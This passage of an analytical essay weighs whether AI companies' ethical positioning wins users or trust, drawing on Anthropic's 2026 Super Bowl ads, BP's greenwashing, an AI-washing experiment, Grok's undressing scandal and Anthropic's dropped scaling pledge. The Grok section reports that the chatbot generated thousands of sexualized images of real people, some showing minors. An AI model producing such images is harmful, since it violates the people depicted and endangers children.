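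Altman was partly right. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published on February 9, the day after the game, described labeled advertisements that would be separate from ChatGPT's answers and would not affect them, while the films showed the opposite. But OpenAI would match advertisements to the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic argued in writing that even separate advertisements give a company a reason to keep people chatting. In his reply, Altman also presented advertising as socially good, as the way to bring AI to billions of people who can't pay for it. Viewers could reasonably have sided with either company.

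### What happened to Claude's downloads

The app analytics firm Appfigures estimated that Claude had 148,000 US downloads from Super Bowl Sunday through Tuesday, 32% more than in the days before. By Friday it had risen from 41st to seventh on Apple's US chart. Perez (2026), in *Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads helped push Claude's app*, attributed the rise to the commercials "combined with" a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model was released on February 5, three days before the game, and ranked second among the 156 models that the research group Epoch AI tracked at the time (*Claude Opus 4.6*).

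EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* reports estimates by the bank BNP Paribas that Claude's daily users rose by 11% after Anthropic's Super Bowl ad, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, and that visits to Claude's site rose by 6.5%. But three weeks later ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, and at that ratio a 2.7% rise for ChatGPT is about 15 times as many people as an 11% rise for Claude.

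Some of the increase after the Super Bowl may also have come from people returning to work on Monday. ChatGPT's daily users rose by about 3% on Monday, March 2, during a boycott, so its 2.7% rise after the Super Bowl may have been an ordinary Monday increase. Claude's usual Monday increase is probably larger, because its users choose it largely for work.

In Appfigures' own account, *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, Ariel (2026) estimates that Claude's downloads rose from about 62,000 a day in mid-January to a peak of 225,000 on February 17, and attributes the rise almost entirely to "a single darkly comedic spot". Ariel's best evidence is a comparison with rival apps. In the week of the game, Claude's downloads were 211% higher than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's were down 2%, Gemini's 12%, Grok's 15% and Perplexity's 18%. That rules out a general surge of interest in chatbots, but other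 events involving Claude that month could also have raised its downloads.

The timing does not fit Ariel's explanation well. Downloads had already reached 116,000 a day in early February, so a third of the total rise came before the game. The films were online by then, but so was the new model. Downloads peaked nine days after the game, and by then Anthropic had changed the free product twice. On February 11 it gave free users features previously limited to subscribers, such as creating spreadsheets and presentations (Engadget, *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier*). A few days later it made another new model the default for free users (Pattanaik 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.6 with expanded coding*). Meanwhile, OpenAI started its advertising test on February 9 and retired GPT-4o on February 13.

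The commercials were also an American event, but most of the growth seems to have been elsewhere. Ariel's totals appear to be worldwide, because they include 56 million ChatGPT downloads in one month. By that count, Claude had about 170,000 downloads on the day of the game, but the US estimate averages only 49,000 a day from Sunday to Tuesday. If both figures are about right, roughly 70% of Claude's downloads came from outside the United States. Anthropic planned to show the commercials in some other countries too, but the new models and free features were available in all of Claude's markets at once.

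The strongest evidence that the commercials had an effect is that downloads rose more in the United States than worldwide. Perez reports that worldwide downloads rose by 15% over the same three days, less than half the American increase. The new model can't easily explain that gap. American press coverage of the quarrel could explain it, but the campaign caused the quarrel.

### The cost of an extra download

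If US downloads rose by 32% to 148,000, the increase was about 36,000, from about 112,000. Anderson (2026) reports in *Many 2026 Super Bowl ads share a common theme* that 30 seconds of airtime during the game cost $8 million on average, with a few spots above $10 million. At the average price, a 30-second ad would have cost about $220 for each extra download. About 125 million Americans watched, so there was roughly one extra download for every 3,500 viewers.

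That price covers only airtime during the game. Anthropic also bought the spot before kickoff, which cost less, and paid for the films. Dubach's *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad* puts the full cost of a 30-second spot at between $16 million and $23 million, including production, talent and the other advertising that the broadcaster expects a buyer to take. NBC wanted buyers to spend another $8 million across its other sports programs, according to Awful Announcing, but only some did.

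The larger uncertainty is which downloads to count. The table uses three definitions of the campaign's effect.

| What counts as the campaign's effect | Extra downloads | Cost of each, airtime only ($8 million) | Cost of each, high estimate ($23 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole US rise over three days | 36,000 | $220 | $640 |
| Only the part of the US rise above worldwide growth | 19,000 | $420 | $1,210 |
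| The whole worldwide rise in February | 3.2 million | $2.50 | $7 |

Before the Pentagon dispute peaked, Ariel projected 5 million downloads in February, and the last row uses that figure. At the mid-January rate, there would have been about 1.8 million. Attributing the whole difference to the television commercial would overstate its effect, because the difference also includes the effect of two new models. Counting only three days of downloads is too strict, because some viewers must have looked up the name later.

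A download is also worth little by itself. In Zou's survey, a quarter of American ChatGPT users had bought a plan. If the same share of the new users subscribed at $20 a month, a cost of $220 per download would mean $880 per subscriber, and each subscriber would have to stay for 44 months to repay the airtime. At $2.50 per download, a subscriber would cost $10 and repay it in two weeks. The published data aren't enough to determine whether the airtime was a bargain or an expensive failure.

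Estimates of app downloads leave out people who opened Claude in a browser. They also do not measure the value of making the company known to investors, job applicants and the managers who choose software for their firms.

Anthropic does not seem to have needed much paid traffic afterward. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that 73.6% of visits to Claude's site were direct, meaning that people typed the address or used a bookmark, and that 0.46% came through paid links. The paid share does not measure the effect of television, because a viewer who types the address after seeing a commercial counts as direct. According to the same report, 45% of new users stay for six months, up from 25%. Users had to join by late March for Similarweb to follow them for six months by September, so the improvement concerns people who arrived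 around or before the two events of early 2026. It suggests that they found Claude worth using, as do the card data on subscriptions.

### Attention and opinion

The commercials attracted attention. The measurement company EDO ranks commercials by how much they prompt people to engage with a brand, and EMARKETER's *AI services beat beer and auto brands in Super Bowl engagement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two spots came 12th and 13th and OpenAI's came 24th. The commercial for ai.com came first, with about nine times the engagement of the median commercial. Hardly anyone knew ai.com before the game, so a brand can come first on this measure without a reputation.

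Measures of sentiment are less favorable. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) reports that the social media analytics firm PeakMetrics counted more than 151,000 mentions of ChatGPT on X and more than 69,000 of Claude. Claude's total was very high for a brand of its size, but for both products about 15% of mentions were positive and 3.5% negative. PeakMetrics thought OpenAI's message may have appealed to more people, since viewers had to know about OpenAI's advertising plans to understand Anthropic's joke.

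Another firm, Meltwater, instead found more positive sentiment toward Anthropic's commercials than toward OpenAI's, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). The two firms classify posts differently, and neither sampled the public. People who post about commercials during a football game are unlikely to be typical of the 125 million who watched it.

Advertising professionals admired the campaign. It won the Super Clio, an industry award for the best Super Bowl commercial, and Marketing Dive quoted praise for making a "brand philosophy" the subject of the commercial. Advertisers tend to admire commercials that take risks, and their judgment is weak evidence of what the audience thought.

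The best published measure of opinion before and after the game is YouGov's, and no AI brand appears in its top ten. Marketing Dive (2026) carries the ranking, which Budweiser, Lay's and Bud Light lead. YouGov compared the week after the game with the week before, and calculated

score = change in ad awareness + change in buzz + 2 × change in consideration.

Buzz is the balance of good and bad things people have recently heard about a brand. A brand that gained six points in awareness, two in buzz and one in consideration would score 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. No AI brand appeared in the separate top fives for men and women either.

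Claude's absence from YouGov's ranking doesn't prove that the campaign failed. YouGov ranked only brands it had tracked continuously since January 16, and it started tracking AI brands at about that time, so Claude may not have qualified. The before-and-after comparison also works best for commercials that people first saw during the game. Anthropic released its films on February 4, so any opinions they changed that week would have raised the "before" figure and made the improvement look smaller. Many respondents also could not have said whether they would consider Claude, since 59% of AI users were aware of it over the following months, and awareness was lower among the general public.

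Even a high score would not have shown that people thought better of Anthropic. None of the score's three parts measures whether people think a company is honest or does good. Consideration comes closest, but people can consider buying Budweiser just because they like beer.

### A promise about the product

Anthropic's message was mostly about what Claude would be like to use. The absence of advertising is a product feature, like speed, and a person can want it without having an opinion about whether Anthropic is good for society. Zou's respondents valued a guarantee of no sponsored answers at $6.46 a month. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of US adults agreed that advertisements make them trust AI search results less. If people downloaded Claude to avoid advertising, the campaign worked as a product advertisement, and its success would not be evidence that a company's goodness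 attracts users.

The promise does imply something about Anthropic's character, since the company was giving up advertising money that OpenAI had decided to take. On the costly-signal view, that should count for more than a slogan if breaking the promise would hurt Anthropic. But the campaign was a weaker signal than it looked. Briefly's *Anthropic's ad skewering OpenAI was the big winner* reports that the spot shown during the game ended with a softer line, saying roughly that ads belong in some places but not in conversations with AI. That line is an opinion about chatbots, and the commitment itself appeared only in the online films and the written announcement. The announcement also allows for a change of policy, since Anthropic says it will be "transparent about our reasons" if it ever needs to revisit its approach.

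Forrester doubts that Anthropic will keep its promise to avoid advertising. Altman once called advertising a last resort, then changed his mind, and Forrester thinks consumers have little reason to expect Anthropic to act differently once its costs rise. It also doubts that consumers care much about advertising. Of 409 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who used chatbots or similar services, 83% said they would keep using free versions that carried advertising, and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. Forrester polled members of its own online community and did not weight the answers, so the figures are rough, but the gap between the two groups is too large for that to matter.

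OpenAI's later statements suggest the same. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its advertising test, and by August it had extended the test to eight more countries. It did not publish the metrics, and it had an incentive to report good news. Still, it probably would not have expanded the test so quickly if it were losing users over the ads.

Some of Anthropic's earlier advertising was closer to a claim of good character. Goldman reports that in May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards around San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". The second apparently referred to OpenAI's board briefly removing Altman in 2023. A company can break a promise like "AI that you can trust" without consequence, because nobody could prove that it had. These billboards would be a better test of whether advertising can improve a company's reputation,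 but a campaign in one city has little effect on national polls.

### The industry's wider efforts

AI companies rarely advertise the industry as a whole, and they don't report image advertising separately from product advertising. The Super Bowl gives some idea of their spending. AdImpact's *Most Streamed Super Bowl Ever* counted 12 AI-related commercials from 11 advertisers, up from five the year before. If each commercial lasted 30 seconds and was sold at the average price, the airtime cost $96 million.

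Most of those commercials showed what a product could do, and some tried to calm fears about AI. In Amazon's, the actor Chris Hemsworth imagined ways its assistant might kill him. By Meltwater's count, nearly half of the online mentions of AI commercials were negative, a much worse reception than Super Bowl commercials got overall. Mentions of AI commercials made up only 6% of all mentions of the game's commercials, so the typical viewer was probably indifferent. Derek Rucker, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, told Marketing Brew that viewers tire of a category when they see too many commercials for it, and that this usually hurts the companies in it.

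Rival ads can also cancel each other out. *Super Bowl Ads* (2018), by Hartmann and Klapper, found that soft-drink makers gained less when two big brands advertised in the same game. For AI companies, such advertising could even harm reputation. A commercial warning that AI is about to betray people with advertising may win users for Claude while lowering opinion of chatbots as a whole.

Companies also spend money on public benefits. Anthropic lists AI tools and training for teachers in more than 60 countries, national education pilots with several governments and discounts for nonprofit organizations. It has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. That is six to nine times the full cost of a Super Bowl spot, and since it is a real expense, it should be more convincing than an advertisement. But few people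 outside government and science are likely to have heard of it. A gift can improve a company's reputation only among people who know about it, and in Chernev and Blair's tooth-whitener experiment, it did so only when they learned of it from somebody other than the company.

Executives' warnings about their own technology are harder to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several other AI leaders called for slower development. A warning might persuade people that its author is responsible, since a company that only wanted sales would keep quiet, or it might just persuade them that AI is dangerous. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, blames "fearmongering" by the industry for some of the public's hostility, and notes that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, according to Pew. In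 the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as industry leaders have also predicted. The public seems to have believed the warnings without thinking better of the people who gave them, although five years of news about AI could have had the same effect on its own.

### Ten points in a month

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Net favorability rose from −9 to +1 in the weeks after the industry's leaders asked for caution. Someone could cite this change as evidence that the September warnings worked.

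Chance could account for much of the change. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, the margin of error is about six points on each month's net figure and more than eight on the difference between two months. Weighting a sample to match the population usually widens these margins. A ten-point change is therefore barely large enough to distinguish from no change.

The groups that moved most were Republicans, who went from −1 to +15, and men aged 55 and over, who went from −10 to +12. But in December 2025 Republicans had stood at +17 and older men at +10, so both groups had returned to about their earlier levels. The September dip is probably what needs explaining. The warnings themselves could have caused it, which would mean that the executives' appeal damaged AI's image at first and the effect then wore off. The September sample could also have been unusual.

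President Trump also held a summit with technology companies in the weeks before the October poll and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". This might explain the large shift among Republicans, but 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

Amodei is the executive best known for urging caution about AI, but his ratings do not suggest that his warnings made him more popular than Altman. In October, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei, 6% viewed him favorably and 12% unfavorably. Altman's figures were 65%, 13% and 22%. Among people with an opinion, about a third viewed Amodei favorably and slightly more viewed Altman favorably, but the samples are too small to tell whether that difference is real.

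### Why the effect of advertising is hard to measure

Even companies with complete sales records struggle to learn whether their advertising is profitable. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analyzed 25 large online advertising field experiments by American retailers and financial firms. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, but the typical estimate of the return on investment had a confidence interval more than 100 percentage points wide, so a firm often could not tell whether it had lost most of the money it spent or made a large profit.

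The difficulty is that one person's advertising costs very little, while purchases vary enormously from one person to the next. Lewis and Rao give the example of a retailer whose customers spend $7 each on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents a customer, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit. To earn a 25% return it needs extra sales of

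0.14 × 1.25 ÷ 0.5 = $0.35 a customer.

The usual formula for the number of people an experiment needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is about

*n* = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)².

Detecting 35 cents against a standard deviation of $75 takes about 720,000 people in each group. Distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even takes about 18 million in each group, because breaking even requires 28 cents and the difference to detect is 7 cents.

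The same arithmetic applies to Claude. Airtime that costs $8 million and reaches 125 million viewers works out to 6.4 cents per viewer. Anthropic would recover that if the campaign led one viewer in 3,750 to buy a $20-a-month subscription and keep it for a year. If 1% of viewers would have subscribed anyway, the campaign would have to raise that to 1.027% to break even. An experiment would need about 2.2 million people in each group to detect the change.

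Opinions are much easier to measure than purchases, which is one reason the advertising industry has many more figures on attention and attitudes than on profit. Morning Consult found in spring 2026 that 17% of US adults trusted Anthropic. An experiment could detect a rise to 19% with about 5,500 people in each group. A company could therefore find out cheaply whether a commercial improved its reputation, but still not know whether the better reputation increased its profit.

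Lewis and Rao warn that companies aim advertising at people who are already likely to buy, so people who saw an ad will buy more than people who did not, even if the ad had no effect. Without an experiment, the resulting error can easily be bigger than the effect a company is looking for, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Super Bowl ads avoid some of this problem because they reach nearly everyone, but that leaves few similar people who did not see them to compare against.

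### What a sound test would need

Experiments on company messages have mostly avoided these difficulties by measuring attitudes toward fictional companies. Prissé and colleagues told participants that a company was transparent, and participants had no reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore measured how much people value a good reputation once they believe in it, but not whether an advertiser could get them to believe in it.

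A better test would randomly assign people to see one of three real advertisements: one for something unrelated, one about what Claude can do, or one about Anthropic's safety work or public benefits. If the second and third groups took up Claude at the same rate, the campaign would have worked by making the name familiar. The goodness view would be supported only if the third group thought better of Anthropic and also used Claude more than the second group did.

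Such an experiment was once impossible on television, because everybody watching a channel saw the same commercial. Streaming services can send different commercials to different households, and AdImpact estimates that 56% of the 2026 Super Bowl audience, or about 74 million people, watched by streaming. That is enough viewers to form the groups of 2.2 million needed, based on the subscription figures. Researchers would also have to match households to subscriptions, follow them for several months, and decide in advance which outcomes to count.

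Past games allow a cheaper approximation. Hartmann and Klapper used the fact that more people watch in cities whose teams are playing, and that advertisers cannot target those cities because they usually buy time well before the teams are known. The New England Patriots played the Seattle Seahawks in 2026, so Boston and Seattle should have had unusually large audiences. If the commercials drove Claude's growth, its downloads should have risen more there than in similar cities, and the gap should have appeared on game day, not on February 5, when the new model came out. Economists have similarly used differences between cities to study the oil company BP's environmental advertising.

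Seattle alone is a poor place to look because it has many software engineers who would have heard about a new model the day it appeared. Boston has many of them too. A careful comparison would use each city's response to earlier Claude releases to estimate how much of the rise would have happened without the football game.

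## What happens when conduct contradicts the image

A company that advertises its good character may suffer more when it behaves badly, because people feel deceived. Or the advertising may protect the company, if people who already think well of it blame the bad news on bad luck. Either way, on the costly-signal view, bad conduct should hurt a company more than good conduct helps it. The best evidence on whether an image protects a company comes from the oil industry, where researchers could compare cities that had seen a lot of one company's image advertising with cities that had seen little.

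### BP and the oil spill

Between 2000 and 2008 the oil company BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a green and yellow sun for a logo and commercials about protecting the environment. People seem to have believed it. In a 2008 survey by a marketing firm, 33% of respondents considered BP a "green" brand, and they ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies. In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and released about 206 million gallons of oil.

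Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, measured how drivers responded to the spill. They took weekly prices from 5,526 gas stations across the eastern and central United States for 2009 and 2010 and subtracted the wholesale price from each. They compared the change at BP stations with the change at stations in zip codes without a BP station, because the spill could also have affected stations near BP's. Their only measure of sales volume was purchases on fleet cards, which businesses and local governments give to employees who drive.

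In May 2010, the first full month after the spill, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the comparison stations. The average gas station's markup that year was 16.3 cents, so BP stations lost up to 18% of their margin. Over the five months until BP sealed the well, prices averaged 1.1 cents lower and fleet-card sales 4.2% lower. If other drivers cut back as much as fleet drivers did, the stations kept

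(1 − 1.1 ÷ 16.3) × (1 − 0.042) = 0.89

of their usual gross profit on gasoline. One of the largest oil spills in history therefore cost BP's stations roughly a ninth of that profit for five months. Prices then recovered, though fleet sales stayed low for at least the rest of the year.

The second part of the study tested whether the earlier advertising had reduced the damage to BP. BP may have advertised most in cities that already liked it, so simply comparing cities could mislead. The researchers instead used the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator that each city held during the years of the advertising campaign. Elections changed how much BP advertising a city saw, because political commercials crowd out other advertising, but they had nothing to do with the city's opinion of BP, because laws fix their dates long in advance.

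By this method, an extra $3.6 million of advertising before the spill reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents a gallon, enough to cancel the average fall of 1.1 cents. The average television market had received only $1.64 million over the nine years. In areas with little advertising, BP also lost about 6% of its share of stations as some owners switched to another brand. It had no detectable loss elsewhere.

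The protection seems to have been strongest in zip codes with more hybrid cars, environmental donors and green buildings, where one would expect the most anger. Barrage and colleagues think the advertising persuaded drivers that the spill was bad luck, although a national commission traced it to a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors. The researchers inferred their explanation from prices and did not survey drivers. If they are right, a company can profit from green advertising without improving its environmental conduct.

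Users of a chatbot can't see how its maker trains it, just as drivers can't see how an oil company drills, so the same thing could happen in AI. But advertising had no detectable effect on the amount of gasoline that fleet drivers bought, which is the study's closest equivalent to the number of people using a chatbot. BP's stations could also win drivers back by cutting prices, whereas most people already use chatbots for free. AI companies haven't had nine years to build an image, as BP did, and Anthropic is unlikely to have much goodwill when most Americans have no opinion of it.

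The type of misconduct matters too. People can attribute a spill to bad luck, and might do the same when a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice. A decision, such as OpenAI's signing of a Pentagon contract, would be harder to excuse that way.

### Lying about the use of AI

*AI-washing* tested how people react when they learn that a company's claim was false. The researchers asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company, PWXL. The company told half of them that it used AI and the other half that it did not. In every version of the scenario, the participant later fell ill and the insurance covered less than expected. Participants then learned whether the company had used AI to calculate their coverage. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

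| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the company | Likelihood of renewing | Feeling of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

The researchers compared insurers that had made the same claim. Among those that denied using AI, secretly using it lowered people's attitudes toward the company by 1.27 points and raised their feeling of betrayal by 1.14. Among those that claimed to use AI, whether the claim was true made no detectable difference. They concluded that hiding AI use is worse for a company than overstating it, perhaps because people expect companies to exaggerate.

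Among insurers that behaved in the same way, however, falsely claiming to use AI did more damage than hiding its use. An insurer that did not use AI lost 0.95 points by claiming that it did, while one that used AI lost 0.37 by hiding it. Both results make sense if participants disliked any association between AI and decisions about their coverage, since the only insurer they rated noticeably higher had neither used AI nor claimed to.

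The insurer that openly used AI was only slightly more popular than the one that hid it, and people were about equally unlikely to renew with either. The experiment had no insurer that said nothing about AI, so it can't show whether a false claim is worse than silence. Participants had also lost money and knew for certain what the company had done, and neither is true of most customers of AI companies.

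### Grok's growth during a scandal

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on one day in early January. Some such images showed minors, according to Kantrowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Big Technology. Europe and India announced investigations, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores.

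Grok's downloads surged as the news broke. Sherwood News reported that the app rose from 44th place in Apple's App Store on December 26 to fourth in January. Fortune cites estimates by Apptopia that Grok's share of the US chatbot app market grew from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, though much of that rise may have come before the scandal. In a filing for investors, SpaceX (2026), which by then owned xAI, reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features on March 31. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* gives a figure of about 89 million for the end of 2025, so the number of users rose by 31% in the three months after the scandal began.

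SpaceX's figure includes people who used Grok inside X, so it overstates how many deliberately chose the chatbot. Sensor Tower later put Grok's share of the world market below 5% at the end of May, much lower than Apptopia's estimate, according to *ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The difference is no evidence that users left, because Apptopia measured daily users of apps in the United States, while Sensor Tower's figures appear to be for monthly users worldwide. Sensor Tower's numbers for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude imply a market of about 2.4 billion users, and 5% of that is about 119 million, so a share just under 5% is consistent with SpaceX's 117 million.

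The scandal may even have helped Grok, because it was free publicity and some people must have wanted the feature that caused the outrage. After the protests, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users but left the separate Grok app largely unchanged, which gave non-paying users a reason to install it. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Grok was the only chatbot that users chose mainly for its content policy.

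xAI's net trust, by contrast, fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026, the largest loss among the ten leading AI brands in the data Laughlin presents. That is a steep fall for a company on which 80% of adults had no opinion. If the same fifth of adults had an opinion a year earlier, net trust among them fell by more than 25 points, equivalent to about one in seven switching from trusting xAI to distrusting it. Some of the loss probably had other causes, since Perplexity lost 5.4 points without a scandal of this kind.

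Anthropic gained 1.4 points over the same year, about a quarter of what xAI lost. The two companies' conduct isn't comparable enough to treat this as a measurement, but the difference fits the costly-signal view that bad conduct moves opinion more than good conduct. The number of Grok users does not fit that view, probably because most of the people who came to distrust xAI didn't use Grok and had no subscription to cancel.

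SpaceX warned investors that two of Grok's less restrained modes carry "heightened risks, including reputational harm", according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The company was evidently willing to accept that risk.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over harm to young users and went bankrupt in 2026. The public did not think especially badly of the company, so a bad reputation probably does not explain its bankruptcy. In March and April 2026, 21% of US adults trusted it and 15% distrusted it, according to Laughlin. Among people with an opinion, its net trust was about +17, nearly the same as OpenAI's, and both companies had lost about the same amount of net trust over the year.

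Legal and business trouble is therefore more likely to be the main cause. Lawsuits cost a company money whatever its users think of it, and they can frighten investors and force changes to the product. Character.AI also depended on a single service, while xAI had a rich owner backing it when Grok got into trouble. Reputation could still have played a part through parents who kept their children off the app or investors who did not want to be associated with it. A national trust score would not capture either effect. Separating the causes would require knowing whether users began leaving when the lawsuits became news, or only after the company restricted its service or ran short of money.

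### The pledge Anthropic dropped

On February 24, 2026, two days before it publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. In that version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

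The promise was never absolute. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the original version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct them.

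Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by citing a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

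In its announcement, Anthropic added three practical reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds were less useful than it had hoped for persuading others of the danger. Second, the US government was putting competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. The research institute RAND had judged that the highest level of security against theft by foreign governments was "currently not possible".

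Anthropic replaced the pause with promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself against them. It kept its existing safeguards. Stricter ones became recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it will follow if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

The public seems hardly to have noticed the change to the pledge. No published poll appears to have asked about it, but polls on the Pentagon dispute, which had been in the news for weeks, suggest that few people would have known about a clause in a technical document. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, reports a survey of 1,976 US adults on February 25, the day after the change. Only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing.

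Two weeks later, nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters surveyed for Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) sided with Anthropic against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Claude's downloads had doubled by then. Digiday concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see". Specialists did notice, and some lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, according to Williams and Freund.

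### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company does public ethics work instead of restraining itself, often to keep regulators away. The term comes from "greenwashing", which BP was accused of early on. CorpWatch's *BP* (2000) defined greenwash as spending more on advertising environmental friendliness than on environmental action. BP called itself the world's largest producer of solar energy after buying a solar company for $45 million, but it spent $26.5 billion on another oil company.

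CorpWatch's test is hard to apply to AI companies because they don't publish what they spend on safety and on image. Another test is whether the ethics work ever made a company do something costly. Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched them on in May 2025. The policy didn't keep regulators away. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic dropped the most expensive part of the policy, the pause, before having to carry it out.

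Williams and Freund offer the best reply to the charge. They criticized the change at first, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They say Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would give it a reason to play down the danger of its models. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last, but warn that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises and that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

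This reply justifies the February 2026 decision better than it justifies the previous two and a half years, when Anthropic's reputation benefited from a promise that was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic has since supported mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems. That counts in its favor, although supporting a law is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

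Critics could fault Anthropic for revising its promise only because it had published one. If the public punished companies for revising their promises but not for making none, the safest policy would be to say nothing. Pfeuffer's results for unlabeled products also suggest that silence does a company little harm.

### How visible conduct must be

Bad conduct drives users away only if they hear about it, disapprove and act on their disapproval. Many people drop out at each step. Suppose that 12% of ChatGPT's American users had heard a lot about the Pentagon dispute, as in ITIF's poll, and that half of them took Anthropic's side. If one in ten of those left, ChatGPT would lose 0.6% of its American users. Attention grew after the poll, but even if three times as many people had followed the dispute closely, the loss would be 1.8%. By the same reasoning, a change to a safety policy that perhaps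 one person in a hundred has heard of would drive away almost no one.

A scandal also has to hold public attention to keep hurting sales. Barrage and colleagues compared BP's losses with Google searches for "oil spill", which peaked on June 4, 2010. BP's prices were lowest in May and its fleet sales were lowest in June, and prices recovered after the leak stopped. An AI scandal that didn't stay in the news for months would probably have a shorter effect.

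Grok's case shows that a highly visible scandal isn't enough to drive users away. Governments on several continents got involved in the undressing scandal, but the harm fell on the people in the photographs, not the users, and nobody had to give up anything useful to keep using Grok. In the choice experiment by Carroll and colleagues, people likewise cared most about the principles that protected themselves. In the Pentagon dispute, users also had an obvious alternative, since news stories that criticized OpenAI named Claude as the chatbot whose maker had refused. Someone disgusted by Grok's images had many chatbots to choose from, but no single rival was known for refusing to make them.
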